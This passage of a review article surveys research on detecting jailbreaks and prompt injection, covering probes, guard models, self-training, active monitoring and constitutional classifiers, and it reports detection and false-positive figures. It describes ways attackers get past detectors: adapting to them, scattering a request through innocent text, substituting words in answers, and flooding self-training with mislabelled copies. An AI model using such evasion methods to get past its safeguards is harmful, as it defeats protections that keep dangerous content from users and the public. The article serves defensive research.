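| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to making up the difference, although Fomin didn't try every setting. The first method was also unstable, with results on BIPIA varying by up to 13 points between training runs.

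The most informative failure came from removing the directions that identify the dataset. Detection improved by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points, so the damage came from removing the dataset directions in particular. If the signals for "this comes from WildJailbreak" and "this is a jailbreak" were separate, removing the first should have helped detection or done no harm. Fomin concludes that the two signals partly overlap.

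Some overlap between the features that identify an attack type and those that identify its source dataset is unavoidable with these datasets. InjecAgent is the only source of injections in tool results, so anything that identifies this type of attack also identifies the dataset. A benchmark with several independent sources for each type of attack, and harmless text in the same formats, would make the two easier to separate.

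### Training without any jailbreaks

A more direct way to avoid learning known templates is to leave jailbreaks out of the training data. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. They then tested it on jailbreaks made by applying three techniques (AutoDAN, CodeChameleon and Adaptive Attack) to other harmful requests.

In terms of the earlier role-play jailbreak, Alert tries to ignore the story and find the prohibited request. It reads the protected model's activations, but at an unusual point. In many language models, part of each layer computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

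$$h = h_c \odot h_g.$$

Lin and colleagues call $h_c$ the context features and $h_g$ the gating features. Most probes read activations that the model computes after multiplying the two entry by entry, which may have shrunk a useful signal. For example, if harmful requests produce 5 in one entry of $h_c$ but the matching entry of $h_g$ is 0.01, the product is only 0.05. Alert therefore trains one classifier on $h_c$ and another on $h_g$, and averages their outputs.

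To check that these lists contain a signal that would carry over to jailbreaks, Lin and colleagues compared the average value of each entry for different kinds of prompt. For entry $i$ and prompt type $p$, they computed

$$\text{RD}(i, p) = \frac{|\text{mean}_{i,p} - \text{mean}_{i,\text{harmful}}|}{\text{sd}_{i,\text{harmful}}},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. A useful entry has a high value for harmless prompts and a low value for jailbreaks, which means that jailbreaks look like plain harmful requests and harmless prompts don't. Suppose an entry averages 3.0 for harmful requests with a standard deviation of 1, 2.7 for jailbreaks and 1.0 for harmless prompts. Its values are 0.3 for jailbreaks and 2.0 for harmless prompts, so a classifier that learned to separate harmful from harmless requests with this entry should also catch jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found many such entries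 in $h_c$ and $h_g$, but none among the 200 best entries in the layer's usual output.

Alert's last step reduces the influence of the jailbreak template by giving less weight to tokens whose features are further from the average for ordinary training prompts. This should work well if the template contains odd text, as many automatically generated ones do. It may work less well on a fluent story written by a person, because the words look much like those in ordinary prompts.

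In a test with Llama 3 and AutoDAN, a classifier on the usual output of the fourth layer was 49.0% accurate, no better than guessing. Switching to the two lists raised accuracy to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%. The model therefore contained the information needed to detect the attacks, but the more common way of reading it missed that information.

### What Alert caught and what was new to it

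Lin and colleagues report average accuracies of 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't give false-positive rates, but for one of the three benchmarks, XSTest, we can work them out from the accuracy and F1 scores. The test had 40 jailbreaks of each kind and 39 harmless prompts:

| Protected model | AutoDAN caught | Adaptive Attack caught | CodeChameleon caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
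| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 3 of 39 |
| Mistral | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 39 |
| Vicuna | 26 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 11 of 39 |

These detection rates are impressive for a detector trained on no jailbreaks. The false-positive rates are about 8%, 3% and 28%. GPT-5 wrote the harmless prompts to resemble the harmful ones, for example by asking how to make a chair instead of a bomb, so false-positive rates on ordinary chat should be lower. But 39 prompts are far too few to show whether Alert could meet a target of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

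Alert's classifiers hadn't been trained on any of the three jailbreak techniques used to test them, but Lin and colleagues had chosen the fourth layer after looking at how prompts from one of them, AutoDAN, differed from harmless and harmful prompts. That probably didn't affect the results much, since Alert did at least as well on the other two techniques in every test.

A bigger limitation is that the training and test requests apparently came from the same benchmarks, with GPT-5 rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones for both sets. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise GPT-5's rewriting as harmless, much as Shire and Kim's encoders seem to have learned the style of the prompts the two researchers wrote. Testing Alert on a benchmark left out of training, with harmless prompts from real users, would help to rule this out.

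The other detectors in the comparison did much worse. JBShield, which normally learns from examples of jailbreaks, caught almost none on Llama 3 when Lin and colleagues trained it on only harmful and harmless prompts. This shows that training on plain harmful requests isn't enough by itself to make a detector recognise jailbreaks. The result leaves open how JBShield would compare with Alert if it had its usual training data.

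### Separating the framing from the goal

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It divides a prompt into a *goal* and a *framing*, which correspond roughly to the payload and the exploit. Its detector, FrameShield, looks for suspicious framing and ignores the goal as far as possible.

They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite jailbreaks and harmless prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. This gave them 6,269 prompts, including the bare goals with no framing. They then trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training made the framing lists similar for prompts that shared a framing, and different otherwise.

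FrameShield flags framings that look unusual compared with about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales a prompt's framing list so that every direction varies equally among the harmless prompts, giving $z$. It then removes the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variation and measures what is left:

$$s(x) = \|z - PP^\top z\|^2,$$

where $PP^\top z$ is the part of $z$ that lies in the removed directions. The threshold should let through 95% of harmless prompts, so even if everything works as intended, the false-positive rate is about 5%.

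Farzam and colleagues say the detector can inherently generalise to unseen goals because it relies on the framing. To test this, they calibrated it on prompts that excluded some categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation. The table gives the accuracy of two versions. One reads the model's last layer, and the other reads whichever layer in the second half of the model best separated harmful from harmless prompts in a calibration set.

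| Protected model | Last layer: familiar goals | Last layer: new goals | Selected layer: familiar goals | Selected layer: new goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 67% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 76% | 79% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 66% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
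| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 72% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 76% | 73% | 89% | 75% |

Farzam and colleagues consider the differences relatively small in most cases. That is fair for the last-layer version, whose average accuracy hardly changed, though it started at only about 73%. The other version's average fell from 81% to 74%, and its best result, on Qwen 2.5, fell from 94% to 65%. The "familiar" figures also match those in the paper's main comparison, which doesn't appear to have left out any categories, so the two columns may differ in other ways besides the goals.

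The separation between goal and framing is also far from complete. On Llama 3, differences in framing explain 22% of the variation in the framing list, and differences in goal explain 18%. A detector that uses this list could easily also respond to the goal, which may be one reason its accuracy changes so much when the goals change.

The experiment used new goals but produced the framings by the same process as before, with GPT-4.1 imitating jailbreaks from an existing collection. For someone worried about new jailbreak templates, new framings matter more than new goals. The network that separates goals from framings was also apparently trained on all of the categories. A harder test would exclude a whole family of framings, such as fiction or claims of professional authority, from every stage of training and calibration.

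### Considering a safe and an unsafe reading

A guard model might handle new attacks better if it reasoned about what the user wants before choosing a label. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained Arbiter, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, to do this. Arbiter writes the best case for reading the prompt as harmless and the best case for reading it as harmful, then compares them and chooses a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also gives the words in the prompt that support that verdict.

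Islam and colleagues argue that earlier guard models learned to justify a label they had already been given. Given a novelist's question about poisons, such a model might choose one reading too soon, while Arbiter has to evaluate both. This procedure doesn't depend on a particular template, so it could in principle work on a new one.

They also changed the training, because the reasoning is much longer than the label. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and one token for the label, ordinary training gives the label about 0.3% of the total weight. Islam and colleagues average the training error separately for each part of the output and then add the averages:

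$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lambda_c \, \frac{1}{|M_c|} \sum_{i \in M_c} -\log p(t_i),$$

where $M_c$ is the set of tokens in part $c$ and $p(t_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The label then counts as much as all of the reasoning if their weights $\lambda_c$ are equal. (A further term encourages the comparison to agree with the correct reading.)

Arbiter has three versions, each trained on a different dataset of safety-labelled prompts. Islam and colleagues report clear gains over other guard models when they test a version on a dataset it wasn't trained on, which makes the result closer to Fomin's than to Alert's or FrameShield's. But a new dataset may not contain new jailbreak templates, since public datasets often overlap. It may also contain many plain harmful requests, and a guard model could improve on those without getting better at recognising new jailbreaks.

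### When the attacker reacts to the detector

In all of these tests, the attacks stay the same whatever the detector does, whereas an adaptive attacker revises a prompt after seeing how the defended system responds. Fomin says that a detector with a small gap in his test may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Farzam and colleagues describe a test in which someone tried to defeat their detector. Lin and colleagues' test includes a technique called Adaptive Attack, but they don't describe aiming it at Alert.

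A detection rate on a fixed dataset is an average over prompts, so it doesn't measure the chance that someone who keeps trying will get past the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of an unfamiliar collection of jailbreaks. One prompt chosen at random from the collection has a 5% chance of getting past it. If the misses are independent, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. One person's prompts tend to resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it.

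More formally, let $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$ be collections of attacks that work on the protected model, and let $T(Q_i)$ be the detector's true-positive rate on each one. An attacker who knows these rates can simply use the collection that the detector handles worst, so the true-positive rate against this attacker is at most

$$\min_i T(Q_i).$$

The detection rate against an adaptive attacker could be much lower than in tests, because the attacker isn't limited to existing collections of jailbreaks. Good results on unfamiliar datasets therefore don't show that a detector will withstand such an attacker, though poor results can show that it is weak. The Llama probe's average accuracy of 81.8% is less relevant here than its 55.8% detection rate on multilingual jailbreaks, provided those jailbreaks work on the model it protects.

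Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2025 to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The large public LLMail-Inject challenge let participants keep revising their emails against known defences, though it tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Microsoft's text classifiers missed many of the emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool, while the generalist judge caught nearly all of them. But the organisers ran the judge afterwards on a fixed set of emails, so its result doesn't show how well it would catch emails revised to evade it.

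The same caution applies to Fomin's probe, which caught 71.4% of the LLMail-Inject attacks in his sample. The attackers adapted their emails to the defences in the challenge and never saw his probe's responses. As a fixed dataset, the emails test a new detector only for distribution shift.

Jailbreakers can often adapt more easily than people who plant injections. A user who sends a jailbreak to a public chatbot sees at once whether it refused, and can try again. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger may never find out whether the assistant read it or whether a detector blocked it. The challenge removed that disadvantage by letting participants try repeatedly.

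## How can a jailbreak detector keep up with new techniques?

Operators can't count on any existing detector to recognise every new attack, so they need a way to keep it up to date. Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels and, separately, testing whether a suspicious prompt works as a jailbreak. Anthropic trains classifiers on examples generated from a written policy, which makes them less dependent on known templates. Researchers have also taught a detector to block a newly found technique from a single example.

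### Retraining on the detector's own labels

When Piet and colleagues left their detector unchanged for nine months, it missed a growing share of jailbreaks. People could label each week's prompts and use them to retrain it, but a large chatbot service receives far too many prompts for that. *Self-training* uses the detector's own verdicts as labels instead. In the version that Piet and colleagues tested, it works like this:

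1. People label the first month's prompts, and the developers train a detector on them.
2. Over the next week, the detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or as harmless.
3. The developers add that week's prompts to the training set, treat the labels as correct, and train a new detector on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and so on.

These are the true-positive rates over the nine months after the first:

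| Training | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A detector can learn to recognise new jailbreaks by retraining on its own answers. Suppose a new template surrounds a phrase from an older template with new wording. The detector flags the template because of the old phrase. After retraining, it also associates the new wording with jailbreaks, so it can recognise a later template that keeps that wording but drops the phrase. This works as long as each change is small enough for the detector to label most of the prompts correctly. Piet and colleagues found that, without retraining, a detector's confidence in its verdicts on jailbreaks fell slowly during 2023, which left plenty of time for retraining. In the last month of data,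 a detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly.

### When self-training fails

If the detector misses most copies of a new template, those copies enter the training set labelled as harmless, and retraining may teach the detector to ignore the template. The quality of the first detector therefore matters a great deal. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one week of human labels at the start:

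| Training | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First week only | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Own labels, retrained weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Own labels, retrained monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Own labels, retrained every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Human labels, retrained weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-training did half a point worse than no retraining. That difference comes from a single run and may be noise, but the gap of more than two points between self-training and human labels is less likely to be. The self-trained detector also couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although it had done so easily when it started with a month of labels.

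Attempts to save compute had similar problems. When Piet and colleagues retrained only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, the true-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining. The detector's labels are probably least reliable on those prompts. Self-training improved the smaller model by only about one point, to 94.6%, far below what it reached with human labels. A classifier added to an unchanged language model fell from 96.4% to 95.6%.

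Self-training could be much harder on real traffic, where jailbreaks may be far rarer than in the *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset, in which they make up about a sixth of the prompts. A detector with a true-positive rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly label about 3,890 of the dataset's jailbreaks and mislabel about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 1,000 jailbreaks, it would produce 997 correct jailbreak labels and 999 wrong ones, so about half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the next training set would be harmless. Piet and colleagues didn't test self-training with so few attacks. An operator could have people check the roughly 2,000 flagged prompts instead of all million, but they wouldn't find the jailbreaks the detector missed.

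Self-training also lets attackers contribute to the training data. Someone with a jailbreak that the detector misses could send it thousands of times, and each copy would enter the next training set with the wrong label. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so their results don't cover this.

### Testing the exploit on other requests

A universal jailbreak has to work with many different harmful requests, however it is worded. Piet and colleagues' other method, *active monitoring*, checks for this directly:

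1. A moderation service reads the model's response to a prompt. If the response is harmless, the check ends there.
2. If the response is harmful, a language model separates the prompt into an exploit $e$ and a payload.
3. The software combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, $q_1, \dots, q_{10}$, each chosen to produce a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
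4. The moderation service labels the type of harm in each response, and the software counts how many different types appear.

If $C(r)$ is the set of harm types in response $r$, and $M$ is the test model, the score is

$$\text{score}(e) = \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{10} C\big(M(e \,\|\, q_i)\big)\Big|.$$

A score of 5 or more counts as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm works better than counting harmful responses. If a long story was written to obtain one particular piece of violent text, the test model may continue the story whatever request the software inserts. All ten responses would then be harmful, but the score would be 1 because they would all be violent. An exploit that the test model refuses scores 0, and a strong universal jailbreak should score close to 10.

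At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this figure as the true-positive rate.) The self-trained detector does better on familiar kinds of jailbreak, but active monitoring is better at finding unfamiliar ones.

Piet and colleagues compared the two methods on AutoDAN and GCG, the automated attacks that the retrained detector mostly missed. They combined 32 AutoDAN exploits and 24 GCG exploits with 50 harmful requests each:

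| Attack | Prompts that drew a harmful response | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN (1,600 prompts) | 77% | 40% | 9% |
| GCG (1,200 prompts) | 74% | 59% | 12% |

The detection rates cover all prompts, including those that failed to draw a harmful response. Among the prompts that succeeded, active monitoring caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% of those from GCG.

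These rates would be poor for a filter but are more useful for discovering a new technique, because an operator needs to catch only one use of it. If each use has an independent 40% chance of detection, five uses give a 92% chance of at least one alert. In practice, some exploits will escape every time for the same reason. Piet and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the second step, where the language model struggles to separate an exploit from its payload if part of the prompt is gibberish.

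The method can miss other jailbreaks too. It ignores those written for a single request, and some long exploits left the test model, Mistral 7B, little room to answer. It could also miss exploits that work only on a more capable model. If a jailbreak gets the protected model to answer in code, the moderation service may classify the response as harmless and end the check at the first step.

### Costs and false alarms in active monitoring

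Active monitoring requires many extra model responses, although the first step removes most of the traffic. Piet and colleagues screened the WildChat prompts in much the same way when they built their dataset. The moderation service flagged the responses to about 1,200 of some 19,700 prompts, and only 54 of those 1,200 prompts were jailbreaks. At that rate, about 60 of every 1,000 ordinary prompts would go on to the later steps, which would require about 600 extra responses from the test model. A protected model with better safety training than Mistral should produce fewer harmful responses and so need fewer of these tests.

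The false alarms include ordinary text with words such as "wound" or "abuse" and harmful requests that Mistral answered without any jailbreak. An operator might want to know about the harmful requests anyway, but a false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for automatic retraining. Piet and colleagues suggest showing the alerts to human analysts, who would still need a way to group them, for example by exploit.

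Active monitoring also works only after the model has written a harmful response. Unless the operator holds back each suspicious response until the tests finish, the first people to use a new jailbreak will get their answers. Holding back a response would mean waiting for ten more.

### Training from a written policy

A detector that looks for prohibited content can depend less on past jailbreaks if it has enough examples of that content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic generate those examples from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution prohibits content about obtaining restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry.

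A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. The researchers then translate and reword these and apply known jailbreak techniques to them. They also have a language model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. If a new type of harm becomes a concern, they can add it to the constitution and generate more data without waiting for people to attempt it.

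One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the response as the model writes it. The output classifier gives a score after every token, and the software stops the response as soon as a score passes the threshold. Because a single high score ends the response, Sharma and colleagues gradually change the training so that the prediction at token $t$ becomes the highest probability so far:

$$p_t = \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k),$$

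where $z_k$ is the classifier's raw score at token $k$. One confident mistake early in a harmless response then affects every later prediction, so the training strongly discourages such mistakes.

### What the first red team found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with large uncertainty. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards.

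This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable in a real product. The practical version had smaller classifiers, more categories of permitted content and different thresholds. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The test included techniques left out of the training data, but no human red team attacked this version for the paper. The 0.38% figure applies only to a constitution about chemical weapons. With a constitution covering the broader set of weapons in the human test, the improved classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

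Willison was disappointed that the challenge counted only universal jailbreaks as successes, because a jailbreak that answered some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs detailed answers at nearly every step of a complicated process. If each of ten steps has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. This calculation supports giving priority to universal jailbreaks, but partial ones still matter because the steps may not be independent and an attacker with nine answers might find the tenth in a textbook.

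Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. It was probably referring to the public demonstration that followed the paper and ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

Further testing found weaknesses in using separate classifiers to check prompts and responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. One scatters the pieces of a harmful request through innocent text, such as computer code, so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. The other gets the model to replace sensitive words with harmless ones, so that the output classifier can't interpret the response without the prompt.

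These disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. The difference suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt. The existing input classifier worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. But it was larger than the old output classifier and had to read every response, which increased the compute used by the safeguards by 50%.

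They reduced the cost by having a cheap classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final system, the cheap classifier is a probe on the protected model's own activations, at every layer. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

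The two make fairly different mistakes, so the combination caught more jailbreaks than either did alone.

The probe has to score a response before it is complete, although each training label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, since half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the raw score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar{z}_t$, and weighting the training error at each token by

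$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar{z}_k}}.$$

A token with an average score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm incurs a very large penalty.

### How much better is the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues had red teams attack each design, with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

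| Design | Compute cost relative to the older design | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, tested again | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the older design. They also compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which is more than seven times as high, but that comparison is not like for like. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version had even lower refusal rates than the final system.

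The system flagged 0.05% of all real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month ending on 1 January 2026, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. This is much better evidence about ordinary use than a small collection of harmless prompts, though chemists and biologists probably see more refusals than other users. In a separate test, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

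The evidence of improved security is weaker because the red teams found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none more than a tenth of the time by chance. The protected models also differed, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. The red teams found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs. This is reasonable evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, but 8 vulnerabilities are too few to rank the three designs.

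No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a more capable or determined group would find. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, which is encouraging but doesn't rule one out.

These results are also limited to a policy on weapons capable of mass harm, where the prohibited content is fairly narrow and technical. A classifier trained on that policy would not have learned to block a jailbreak that produces a fraudulent email. Extending the policy to all prohibited content would probably cause more false alarms, because the boundaries are less clear.

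### Learning from one example

An operator who has found a new technique wants to block it before it spreads. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a detector can do this with only a few examples. Their method depends on *proliferation*, in which a language model summarises how a jailbreak works and then writes many similar ones for other harmful requests. They generated about 1,000 variants of each technique and tried five ways of using them:

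- writing phrase rules
- fine-tuning a guard model
- training a simple classifier on embeddings
- showing a guard model the five most similar jailbreaks before it judges a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

The tests covered six techniques, including encoded requests, conversations that escalate gradually and long prompts filled with examples of compliance. Given one successful example of each, the fine-tuned guard model reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. When Peng and colleagues altered the techniques, for example by using a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. Phrase rules also worked well on the original techniques, cutting their success rate to less than a fifteenth of what it had been, but worked much less well on the altered ones.

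With one real example of each technique and no generated variants, attacks on the fine-tuned guard model had an average success rate of 12% across the original and altered versions. Using the full set of variants cut this to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training.

These altered attacks are still versions of techniques the detector had learned, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would recognise a new, seventh technique. The figures for harmless prompts are also somewhat favourable, because the training and the test both used prompts from WildChat. Fine-tuning the guard model barely increased refusals on that collection, but it might increase them more on a different one.

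An example is worth most when later attacks resemble it, as *GuardrailAgent*'s uneven progress on copied templates and PAIR also suggests.

Learning from examples can't help until someone finds the attack. If people use a new jailbreak $u$ times a day, the number of uses before the detector can block it is roughly

$$N = u\,(d_{\text{find}} + d_{\text{fix}}),$$

where $d_{\text{find}}$ is the number of days it takes to notice the attack and $d_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of days it takes to update the detector. At 40 uses a day, taking five days to find an attack and two to fix it allows 280 uses. Reducing the fix to a few hours would still allow more than 200.

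Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much harm a single response can cause. Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage or an attacker needs a long series of answers. If a single response can cause serious harm, blocking the next one is too late. They also warn that attackers who know about the update process might design attacks to exploit it.

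### Choosing between the methods

The four methods need different things from an operator and handle different degrees of novelty:

| Method | Human labels | Delay with a new technique | Main cost | What it can recognise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-training | About a month of prompts at the start | Up to a week with weekly retraining | Retraining on a growing dataset | Gradual changes to familiar jailbreaks |
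| Active monitoring | None for training | Tests begin after a harmful response | About ten extra responses for each suspicious prompt | Unfamiliar exploits that work with many requests |
| Written policy | None for individual prompts, but someone must write the policy | None if the classifier already recognises the content | Generating data, training, and screening every exchange | New wording for content that the policy covers |
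| Learning from examples | At least one confirmed attack for each technique | Time to find the attack and update the detector | Generating variants and fine-tuning | Variants of a technique that someone has found |

For content that could do serious harm in a single response, a policy-trained classifier is the best starting point, because it can block a new jailbreak on its first use. It also has the best evidence from human attackers and real traffic, though nearly all of it comes from the company that built the classifier. For general jailbreaks, self-training takes fewer resources to set up, but an operator shouldn't rely on it alone, since it is most likely to fail when a technique changes abruptly.

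### What layers add

The methods are more useful together because active monitoring can find the first example of a new technique, and proliferation can turn that example into training data. A person needs to confirm the example before proliferation, or the system would generate a thousand variants of any false alarm. Sharma and colleagues also recommend combining their classifiers with rapid response and monitoring for new jailbreaks.

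Piet and colleagues found some direct evidence for combining two layers. When active monitoring checked everything the self-trained detector had passed, the true-positive rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Of the jailbreaks the detector had missed, 57% had drawn a harmful response, and active monitoring could catch three quarters of those. Given the size of the dataset, these percentages probably describe about seven missed jailbreaks, of which active monitoring caught three. The AutoDAN and GCG results are better evidence that active monitoring helps, because the self-trained detector missed most of those attacks.

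A first layer that uses little compute can also make it practical to run a better second layer. Cunningham and colleagues' probe could flag 5.5% of traffic without annoying users, because a flag only sent the exchange to a larger classifier. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, it would have refused more than 100 times as many exchanges as the combined system did. But the larger classifier only reads flagged exchanges, so it can't catch a jailbreak that the probe misses.

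Layered detectors add less protection when they miss the same attacks. Some attacks on Anthropic's first system got past both classifiers by combining a disguised request with a disguised answer. Letting one classifier read both sides of the exchange solved this, but human attackers had to find the weakness first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend regular human red-teaming as well as automated tests, because a detector developed using only synthetic attacks may work mainly on those attacks.
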